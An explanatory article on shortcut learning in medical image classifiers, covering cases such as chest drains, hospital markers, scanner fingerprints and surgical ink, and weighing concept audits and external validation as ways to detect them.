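# Can concept-level audits catch spurious shortcuts in clinical AI before deployment?

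## What is a shortcut, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A medical image classifier takes a scan, a tissue slide or a photograph and returns a score for a disease, such as the likelihood that a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. A neural network learns how to assign this score from past images with known diagnoses, and it can use any pattern that occurs with the diagnosis in those images. Some of these patterns are not signs of the illness. They might come from a hospital's metal tag in the corner of the film, a tube left by treatment, or the noise of one make of scanner. A classifier that uses such a feature has taken a shortcut. It can do well in testing and then fail on patients who lack the feature.

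Concept audits are methods for catching shortcuts before a hospital starts using a model. An auditor picks a property that a person can name, such as "chest drain", and tests whether the trained model represents it or depends on it. The argument for these audits is that ordinary tests miss shortcuts.

### Training, testing and three numbers

A developer starts with images labeled, for example, "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". During training, the network scores an image, and an algorithm compares the score with the label and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error slightly. After many rounds, the average error over the training images is small.

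The developer holds back some images to check that the network has not just memorised the others. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual three-way split: a training set to fit the model, a validation set to monitor progress, and a test set that stays untouched until training is over. The split is normally random. *Advancing skin cancer detection through deep learning*, for example, used 80% of its 79,246 skin images for training and 20% for testing, and kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split.

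Three numbers usually summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves alone. Writing TP and FN for diseased patients whom the model catches and misses, and TN and FP for healthy patients whom it clears and wrongly flags:

- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

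Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the model raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, does not depend on a single threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn person with the disease scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

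All three are averages over whoever happens to be in the test set, and that is where the trouble starts.

### The chest drain

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by pushing a flexible tube, a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. The tube shows up clearly on an X-ray. So the disease reaches the image along two routes:

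- disease → altered lung → image
- disease → treatment → drain → image

The classifier has to work backwards along the arrows, from image to disease. Everything downstream of the disease is therefore evidence for it, treatment included. Treatment is a confounder here: a variable linked both to the image and to the diagnosis label. (Statisticians usually keep the word for a common cause. A hospital can be one, if it receives more collapsed lungs than its neighbours and also has its own X-ray machines. Papers on medical imaging tend to use the word more loosely.)

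In this invented example, 500 patients have a collapsed lung, and 400 of them have a chest drain. Another 500 patients do not have a collapsed lung, but 25 of them have a drain for some other reason. The 80% share of drains among patients with a collapsed lung is plausible, since *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a dataset in which over 70% of pneumothorax cases had a tube. Model A detects only drains. Model B ignores drains and uses the appearance of the lung, and it works imperfectly but equally well in every patient.

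| Patients | Number | Alarms from model A | Alarms from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 475 | 0 | 24 |

Both models flag 400 of the 500 sick patients (80% sensitivity) and raise 25 false alarms among the other 500 (95% specificity). If each model answers only yes or no, both also have an AUC of 0.875, counting ties as half. But model A misses all 100 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, who most need an alarm. The 400 it flags already have a chest tube, so a doctor has presumably already found the collapsed lung.

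### Why a test set from the same source cannot expose this

Suppose the developer had set aside a random fifth of these patients for testing. The test set would include about 100 people with a collapsed lung, about 80 of whom had drains, and about 100 people without a collapsed lung, about 5 of whom had drains. Model A would again score about 80% and 95%. Testing ten times as many patients from the same source would only make those two estimates more precise.

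*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the problem its current name, describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but it dropped to guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location instead of shape. Geirhos and colleagues argue that no score can show which of the two a network has learned if the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Jones and Glocker (2025) add in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that even a "perfect" model, with no errors on such a test, would reproduce whatever bias the dataset contains.

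Anyone who checked the untreated patients in the test set separately would see model A fail. But they would first have to suspect drains and know which images contain one, and CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, does not come with drain labels. If a shortcut matches the diagnosis perfectly in the available data, there is no such subgroup to check.

Real models are rarely as crude as model A, because they combine different kinds of evidence. In the example, a drain is 16 times as common among the sick as among the healthy (80% against 5%). Suppose the lung's appearance on an X-ray is ambiguous and alone puts the chance of disease at 50%. If lung appearance and drain are otherwise independent, the best estimate for these 1,000 patients is 94% with a drain and 17% without. A model that makes this adjustment has a lower average error than one that ignores the drain,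 so training favors it and it scores better on the test. But it will be overconfident about treated patients and will underestimate the risk for untreated patients whose X-rays are ambiguous.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) measured how strongly a network can rely on this shortcut. Kina and Petersen built a training set from CheXpert in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the others had none, then trained a standard network on it in the ordinary way. The AUC was 0.995 on test images where the drain agreed with the diagnosis. It fell to 0.226 on images where the sick patients had no drain and the healthy ones did, which means that the network usually ranked the healthy patient above the sick one. Model A would score 1 and 0 on these two groups. The correlation in this training set was engineered, but a gap also appears in data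 that has not been rearranged. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites an overall AUC of 0.87, with 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without.

The network learns to rely on the drain rather than the lung partly because it is trained only on images and labels, with no statement of what a collapsed lung is. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, add that when two features both predict the label, ordinary training tends to give priority to the easier one. A bright plastic tube is easier to detect than a faint line at the edge of a lung. Kina and Petersen argue that foundation models, large networks pretrained on huge image collections, do not solve the problem, because a drain that such a network can recognise still predicts the label.

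### Encoding and reliance

A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on and that predicts the label in the available data, but that is not a sign of the disease. A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the model's output. A model can also encode a feature without relying on it, which means that someone can read the feature off the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute, even though the model doesn't use it. Without evidence of reliance, a feature that meets the other two conditions is only a candidate shortcut.

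The difference between encoding a feature and using it matters because networks encode a lot of information they weren't trained to predict. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained networks to find disease on chest X-rays, froze them, and could then predict a patient's age, sex and race from the activations. This doesn't prove that the networks used those attributes to find disease. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) explain in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* that a model must encode a feature to use it as a shortcut, but may also encode it incidentally. Separate measurements are needed to determine whether the model uses the feature.

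### Four kinds of shortcut

Shortcuts differ in what an auditor would have to look for, and it helps to sort them that way.

The simplest shortcuts are visible objects that a person can point to. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists chest drains, surgical skin markings next to a mole, and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray among the known cases. *ShortKit-ML* also lists rulers.

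Image-wide properties such as blur, contrast or noise have no outline, and they also affect a network's layers differently from localised marks. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to chest X-rays and measured how confident a simple classifier was when given each layer's activations. Diffuse noise produced overconfidence in the earliest layers, while localised marks did so mainly in later ones. An auditor who inspects only one layer could therefore miss a shortcut.

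Other shortcuts are traces of care and equipment, such as the scanner model, the acquisition protocol or the hospital's workflow. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) counts these among the main sources of medical shortcuts. A drain is also a trace of care, but it is easiest to treat as an object. In harder cases, the image contains no distinct object to point to. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) notes that networks can identify which hospital submitted a tissue slide even after software has evened out the staining. The trace may consist partly of contrast or noise, so this kind of shortcut overlaps with the image-wide kind. It differs in that the auditor may know the scanner from the file's records without knowing which pixels reveal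 it.

The last kind is patient characteristics, mainly age, sex and race. How accurately they can be predicted from an image varies a lot. Jones and Glocker trained networks to predict them directly and got an AUC of 0.98 or higher for sex from chest X-rays, but only 0.64 from retinal photographs. In 1.3 million pathology slides from 25 organs, Chen and colleagues found average AUCs of 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported race. They stress that these results don't show that a diagnostic model uses the information.

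### When a correlate is legitimate evidence

It is harder to tell whether a feature is a sign of the disease when the feature is a patient characteristic, such as age or race. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) compares two cases. In the first, a model predicts Alzheimer's outcomes from brain scans and uses the patient's apparent age. Age is a recognised risk factor and will remain one in the clinic, so forcing the model to ignore it would make the predictions worse. In the second, a model predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions and uses race, which is linked to the results only because unequal access to dermatologists has skewed who appears in the data. The two datasets can have the same statistical structure, so telling the two kinds of link apart requires knowledge from outside the data.

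Jones and colleagues suggest a useful rule of thumb, which is to imagine the model working in a setting free of the bias and ask whether the link would still be there. The rule needs care, though. Chest drains accompany collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in every hospital, so a hasty reading would accept the drain as valid evidence. But a tool meant to alert doctors to a new pneumothorax reads the X-ray before anyone has inserted a drain, so it can't rely on seeing one. For a different task, such as counting past pneumothorax cases in an archive, the drain would be sensible evidence. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this dependence on the task part of its definition.

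A model can rely too heavily on even a legitimate correlate. Breast cancer is far more common in women, but a model that relies heavily on sex will miss it in men, an error Brown and colleagues call stereotyping. Yang and colleagues propose that a model's reliance on a characteristic should match its true causal effect. That standard is clear but hard to apply, because the effect is seldom known precisely. Removing the characteristic altogether has drawbacks too. Most of the demographic signal in brain scans comes from anatomy, according to *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026), so removing all of it risks removing clinical information. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) conclude that a model free of demographic encoding is neither necessary nor sufficient for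 fairness.

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) surveys the literature and finds four grounds on which researchers call a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise, a human would not use it, or it does harm. The drain correlation generalises well enough, and a radiologist would certainly notice the drain. The objection has to be that the drain is irrelevant to finding untreated disease and that relying on it harms patients whose disease is missed.

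Researchers differ on who should decide whether a model may rely on a feature such as age. Jones and Glocker give the job to a domain expert, who goes through the causal pathways one at a time. Yang and colleagues leave the use of demographic proxies to whoever deploys the model. Brown and colleagues advise consulting subject experts and patient groups. These answers are compatible up to a point, but only the deploying hospital knows at what stage of care the tool will run, and the developer usually knows most about the training data, so neither can decide alone. An audit can establish that a model relies on age, but whether it should is a clinical and ethical judgment.

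### Checks beyond the ordinary test

Three kinds of check go further than testing on a random split of the data. External validation measures a model's performance on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. A stress test runs the model on subgroups or altered images chosen to break a suspected dependence. For example, X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains can help test whether the model relies on the drain to detect the collapse. A concept audit uses the trained model's internal activations or outputs to test whether the model encodes or relies on given concepts.

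## Which shortcuts have been found in medical imaging models?

In one of the earliest well-documented cases, external validation showed that models were using the hospital itself as a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's patient-care network. The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

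A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The two hospitals' different pneumonia rates account for most of the gap. In the combined data, 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient for pneumonia risk, without using any information about the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861. Networks can easily follow such a rule, since one that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

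The network did about as well in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, as it did on images from each of the hospitals it was trained on. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, and in those tests knowing the hospital could not help it. The score of 0.931 was misleading, and a hospital buying the model might have expected it to perform that well.

Zech and colleagues also tested directly whether the pneumonia rates were the cause. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The shortcut seems to have both inflated the model's test score and made it worse at finding pneumonia. The evidence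 for the harm is weaker, though, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the uncertainty ranges around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, suggested that the network recognised a hospital by the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital from the network. When Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions in NIH images were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

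A model trained at a single hospital can also learn shortcuts. On portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, a network perfectly distinguished images taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department to help predict it. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

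### Scanners and the patient's path through the hospital

Several of the same researchers then tested how much of a diagnosis such traces could explain. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of them with a fracture. They ran the images through a network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained a simple classifier on the resulting features. It detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same features also predicted which scanner took the image (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had ordered it as a priority (AUC 0.79).

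Badgeley and colleagues tested what the fracture score depended on by keeping the 207 fracture images in the test set and varying the fracture-free comparison images.

| How the researchers chose the fracture-free images | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient variables and hospital variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

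An AUC of 0.52 is no better than guessing. At almost the same threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged 49 of the 209 randomly chosen images and 128 of the 204 fully matched ones. An auditor who had balanced only age and sex would have seen almost no change.

This is strong evidence that the classifier relied on something other than the fracture. It doesn't show that the scanner was responsible, because the last comparison matched many variables at once. Later papers have sometimes been imprecise about this. *ShortKit-ML*, for example, cites the study as a case of scanner identity predicting fracture labels with perfect accuracy, but the perfect score was for recognising the scanner.

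The classifier was also weak, working from X-rays shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on a much better hip fracture model from Adelaide, its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model zoomed in on the hip joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and was trained on partly hand-curated labels and only on emergency patients. The Adelaide data offered fewer variables to match on, so an unrecorded variable could still be linked to fracture. Still, a model with a clear image of the fracture seems to rely less on information about the scanner.

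The newest case of this kind comes from photoacoustic imaging, in which a probe sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. Doctors hope to use it to map blood oxygen, among other things. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of one commercial type and found that each left its own fingerprint on the image. Broken sensors caused streaks, electrical noise formed rings, and laser energy varied from machine to machine.

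Two of the machines had scanned the calves of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. After Bender and colleagues corrected the images for the known faults, a network could still distinguish the two machines with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC was 0.98 using only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, when it included all the laser's wavelengths.

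A model that recognises the machine does no harm unless the machine also predicts the disease. In this group the machine barely predicted it, because both machines had scanned sick and healthy people in similar proportions. Bender and colleagues therefore created a link by choosing which patients to train on. They measured its strength with the phi coefficient (φ), which is 0 for no link and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. If half of the patients are sick and each machine scanned half of them, a φ of 0.5 means that 75% of one machine's patients are sick and 25% of the other's. Kina and Petersen used the same proportions for chest drains.

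A network trained on a link of that strength did well only on test sets with an equal or stronger link in the same direction. Its AUC fell steadily as the link in the test set weakened and then reversed. Bias appeared even at a strength of 0.25, or 62.5% against 37.5%, an imbalance that could easily arise when two hospitals pool their patients. With a perfect link, the network classified every patient from one machine as sick and every patient from the other as healthy. Part of the reason is that the disease is hard to see in these images. Networks detected it with an AUC of only about 0.77, so the machine was a much easier clue.

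When the training data contained no link, the network still encoded the machine in its early layers, but its diagnoses were about equally accurate on both machines. One weakness of the experiment is that the two machines were different versions of the same type, one with European approval and one without. Identical machines might be harder to tell apart. Bender and colleagues found the same pattern with a transformer, a newer network design, and they expect models that combine images with text to have the problem too.

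### Ink on the skin and tubes in the chest

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports how this ink affected a melanoma network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink. They then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures and ran the network again.

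| Pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Among the 107 benign moles, false alarms rose from 17 to 58 when ink was present. The comparison used the same moles with and without ink, so it is very direct evidence that the network relied on the ink. Its perfect sensitivity with ink doesn't make up for the false alarms, because it gave higher melanoma scores to benign and malignant moles alike.

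The AUC changed little even though false alarms more than tripled, because the ranking of the moles can stay much the same if ink raises every score. The AUC would have been far worse if only the benign moles in the test set had been marked with ink. The model did better on the cropped pictures than even on the clean ones, so cropping out the surrounding skin may have helped for reasons other than removing ink.

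The researchers suspect that the melanomas in the network's training set of more than 120,000 images often had ink around them. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since doctors mark moles that look dangerous.

Chest drains are a similar case, with more serious consequences. The AUCs given earlier for collapsed lung (0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without) come from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network that Zech had trained on the NIH chest X-rays and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. A check of every collapsed lung in the test set then found a drain in 80% of them. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.90 for cases with a drain and 0.60 for those without.

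The radiologist had suspicions before looking at the images. Zech and colleagues had warned about drains a year earlier, citing a 2017 blog post in which Oakden-Rayner described problems with the NIH collection.

A model can perform worse on one group of patients than another without using a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined the Adelaide hip model, which caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Subtle fractures are hard to see, which is enough to explain the difference. Untreated collapsed lungs might likewise be smaller on average than those doctors decide to drain, which would make them harder for any model to detect.

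Later work suggests that this innocent explanation is incomplete. Kina and Petersen's network, described earlier, ranked healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them, which a difference in difficulty alone wouldn't explain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined the gap in how well models for collapsed lung perform on men and women. Drains are not equally common in the two sexes, and when the researchers balanced the CheXpert data so that they were, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of it. An ordinary fairness check would have found the gap without identifying drains as a cause.

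Other shortcuts are not tied to a single object. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* attributes most of the performance of typical COVID-19 X-ray models to shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* (2025) hid parts of medical images from networks and found strong signs that chest X-ray models use irrelevant regions. The AUC gave no such sign for glaucoma detection. The paper warns that a network can focus on the right part of the eye and still use the wrong feature.

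### Race, sex and beer

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021; usually cited as Gichoya et al., after the version published in 2022) reported that networks can recognise a patient's racial identity in medical images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) explains in its review of earlier work that the result holds for several types of scan and that human experts cannot perceive the signal. The ink and the drain, by contrast, are visible to someone who knows about them.

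This finding alone doesn't show that diagnostic networks rely on race, so race is only a candidate shortcut. The paper matters because it undermined the assumption that a model can't discriminate by race if nobody tells it the patient's race and no doctor can see it in the image.

Achara and colleagues try to determine whether a model uses a characteristic, not just whether it can recognise it. They train one network to predict sex and another, on data balanced by sex, to detect the disease. They then rank regions of the images by their importance to each network and to the model under audit. If the audited model's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's is, the model is probably using cues related to sex. In tests on chest X-rays and brain scans, their measure of this similarity rose with the strength of the link between sex and disease in the training data.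 The evidence is still a correlation between maps, and a region can matter to both tasks for different reasons.

*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) identified sex as a source of bias in photoacoustic imaging. A year later, the work on machine fingerprints by Bender and colleagues found that the machine was a stronger clue than sex. On a scale of statistical dependence from 0 to 1, they measured 0.440 for the machine and 0.067 for sex in the uncorrected images. After correction, the values were 0.189 for the machine and 0.103 for sex.

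Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a small standard network to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient frequently ate refried beans or drank beer. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. A knee doesn't show what a patient drinks, so the networks were relying on shortcuts. When the researchers removed the influence of certain variables, such as the maker of the X-ray machine or the clinic, the networks used other patterns instead. They could also predict the year the X-ray was taken.

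These scores are modest, and they may be less absurd than they look. Beer drinking varies with age and sex, and X-rays carry information about both, so the network could be predicting beer drinking from those traits. A respectable AUC therefore doesn't prove that an image contains direct evidence of the thing predicted.

Hill and colleagues caution that a network able to learn to spot a variable does not necessarily use it when trained for another task, such as diagnosis. They write that their result "merely establishes potential". The same caution applies to the hip study, where the perfect score for recognising the scanner would have been little evidence of a shortcut without the matched comparisons.

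### Research models and products

The table sets out the main cases. The last column matters most to a hospital that is deciding whether to buy a model.

| Feature and task | Kind of shortcut | How researchers found it | Study | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, in pneumonia detection | Trace of care and equipment | Tests at other hospitals, then a network trained to name the hospital | Zech and colleagues | Research |
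| Patient and hospital variables, in hip fracture detection | Patient characteristics and traces of care | Test images matched on those variables | Badgeley and colleagues | Research |
| Violet ink, in melanoma detection | Visible object | The same moles photographed with and without ink | *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* | Product approved in Europe |
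| Chest drain, in collapsed lung detection | Visible object | A radiologist's review of the model's errors | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Research |
| Race, in several types of scan | Patient characteristic (candidate only) | Networks trained to predict race | Banerjee and colleagues | Research |
| Beer and beans, in knee X-rays | Demonstration, no disease involved | Networks trained to predict diet | Hill and colleagues | Research |
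| Sex, in pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | Patient characteristic | Importance maps compared across three networks | Achara and colleagues | Research |
| Individual machine, in artery disease | Trace of equipment | Hardware measurements, then training sets with links of different strength | Bender and colleagues | Research |

Only the ink case involves a product. Little is public about shortcuts in authorised or deployed devices, which reflects who has tested them more than how common the problem is. Outsiders can run a test like the ink one if they can submit images to the product and read its scores. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021) describes a similar test of a market-approved melanoma network, using the small rulers that cameras add to images. Matching patients as Badgeley and colleagues did also requires detailed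 hospital records, and reading a network's activations requires access to the network itself.

The public usually sees only overall accuracy. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) evaluated commercial software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The software caught 86.8% of clots in practice, against 94.9% in the maker's submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while its specificity was 99.1%, against 90.1%. A shortcut could have caused the drop in clots caught, but a higher alarm threshold would both lower that figure and raise specificity. The researchers also could not confirm that the hospitals were running the version the FDA had reviewed. Without results for subgroups or altered images, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

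Public files often don't contain enough information to investigate further. According to a 2025 review cited in the same paper, nearly half of the FDA's decision summaries for radiology AI left out the study design or the sample size. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) also describes gaps in the reporting on FDA-cleared devices.

Products don't necessarily share all the faults of research models. Badgeley and colleagues point to OsteoDetect, an FDA-authorised fracture detector whose description suggests that its makers trained it on outlines of fractures. A network trained that way is less able to rely on the corner of the image than one trained with only a yes-or-no label for the whole X-ray. However, the melanoma network had passed a regulator's review, and felt-tip pen marks still tripled its false alarms.

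### How many cases did a concept method find first?

None of the cases in the table began with a method that looks for concepts in a network's activations. The ink study is a concept audit in the broad sense, because the researchers changed a feature they could name and measured the effect on the output, but it is equally a stress test. In the other cases, suspicion of a shortcut came from a weak result at another hospital, a radiologist noticing a pattern in the errors, or knowledge of how hospitals and machines work.

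After the radiologist had spotted the drains, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked whether an algorithm could have found them unaided. They grouped the test images of collapsed lungs by the similarity of their activations near the network's output, then compared a high-error group with a low-error group. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error images and 84% of the low-error images, a difference a radiologist shown the two groups would probably have noticed. The same procedure failed on X-rays of bones and joints. Metal hardware was about equally common in both groups (29% and 26%), although the network performed much better on images with hardware. Grouping also doesn't identify the feature, so a person still has to look at the images and recognise what they have in common.

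Concept methods get less attention than their promise might suggest. *RoentMod*, a 2026 tool that edits chest X-rays to reveal shortcuts, sorts most existing techniques into heat maps, shortcut testing and image editing, with no separate category for concept methods. *ShortKit-ML* includes a method based on concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that represent a concept. Its developers benchmarked 13 of their 20 detection methods but left out the concept method because it needs a user to supply examples of each concept. Achara and colleagues consider this requirement a drawback and designed their own method to work without it.

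That requirement largely explains the record. Someone who collects example images of chest drains already suspects that a model uses them as a shortcut, so the discovery comes before the audit. A concept method could still be valuable for checking a new model for known shortcuts, such as those in the cases above.

The list of known shortcuts is probably skewed towards those that researchers can see or that hospital databases happen to record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that comparing groups by recorded categories can't reveal a weakness tied to properties of the image signal that no clinical log contains. Even the reversed colours at Mount Sinai, which were visible to the naked eye, went unnoticed until someone looked.

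## Does testing at other hospitals reveal shortcuts?

Unlike most other checks, external validation, which tests a model on patients from new hospitals, can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Performance falls if the model relies on a feature that accompanies the disease at the first hospital but not at the second. But the test misses the shortcut if the feature accompanies the disease just as often at both hospitals, because performance then stays the same.

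### A second hospital for the chest drain

Model A from the earlier example detects only drains, so its sensitivity is the share of patients with a collapsed lung who have a drain, which was 80% at the first hospital. The table shows how both models would perform at three other hospitals, assuming that 5% of patients without a collapsed lung have a drain at every hospital and that model B, which uses the appearance of the lung, works equally well at all of them.

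| Share of collapsed lungs with a drain | Sensitivity of model A | AUC of model A | Sensitivity of model B | AUC of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.875 | 80% | 0.875 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.575 | 80% | 0.875 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.95 | 80% | 0.875 |

Model A misses every untreated patient at all three hospitals, but testing reveals the problem only at the hospital with few drains. At the hospital with a 95% drain rate, model A looks better than it did originally, and better than model B.

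Most real models rely on a drain only in part. Suppose a model catches a share *s*₁ of collapsed lungs with a drain and a share *s*₀ of those without, and that a share *p* of collapsed lungs have one. Then:

- sensitivity = *p* × *s*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *s*₀
- change in sensitivity between hospitals = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

In the second line, the first bracket describes the hospitals and the second bracket describes the model. If the hospitals use drains equally often, the change is zero no matter how heavily the model relies on drains.

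Small drops in sensitivity are also easy to miss. A model that catches 90% of cases with a drain and 50% of those without has a sensitivity of 82% at the first hospital, where 80% of cases have a drain. At a hospital where 60% have one, its sensitivity is 74%. If the second test includes only 50 patients with a collapsed lung, the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, which is larger than the 8-point drop.

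External validation should therefore work best against shortcuts specific to one hospital, such as the metal tokens and scanner traces in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. It should work less well against shortcuts that come from standard medical care, such as chest drains, because doctors everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, a review of cancer imaging, argues that a true external test needs a real difference in scanners, protocols, patients or health systems, so a sister hospital with the same machines and treatment guidelines is a weak test.

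### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of the University of Washington investigated why in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a 2020 preprint published in a journal in 2021. They suspected the training data, because many of the networks had learned from COVID-19 cases in one image collection and patients without COVID-19 in another, so any difference between the two collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

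DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets. The first, called the web dataset here, followed the usual approach. Its COVID-19 cases came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and its negatives were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. The second, the Valencia dataset, was meant to be fairer. It combined 1,596 COVID-19 images with 96,270 others from the same region of Spain, and a single research team published both collections. The researchers trained a standard network on each dataset and tested each network on both.

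| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Web dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the network trained on the web dataset lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The network trained on the Valencia dataset lost even more, which surprised the researchers because they had expected images from one region to offer fewer shortcuts. But the Valencia negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods. Front-to-back views, which are common for sicker patients, also made up about 58% of the positives, compared with about 5% of the negatives.

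A drop in performance could have had causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. Simpler networks did no better on the other dataset, so model complexity was not the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some images labeled positive may have shown normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

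The researchers first made heat maps to find out which features the networks used. For each map, they gradually blended the X-ray with reference images of patients without COVID-19 and added up how strongly each pixel affected the network's score during the blending. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows drawn on the images, the images' edges and the diaphragm.

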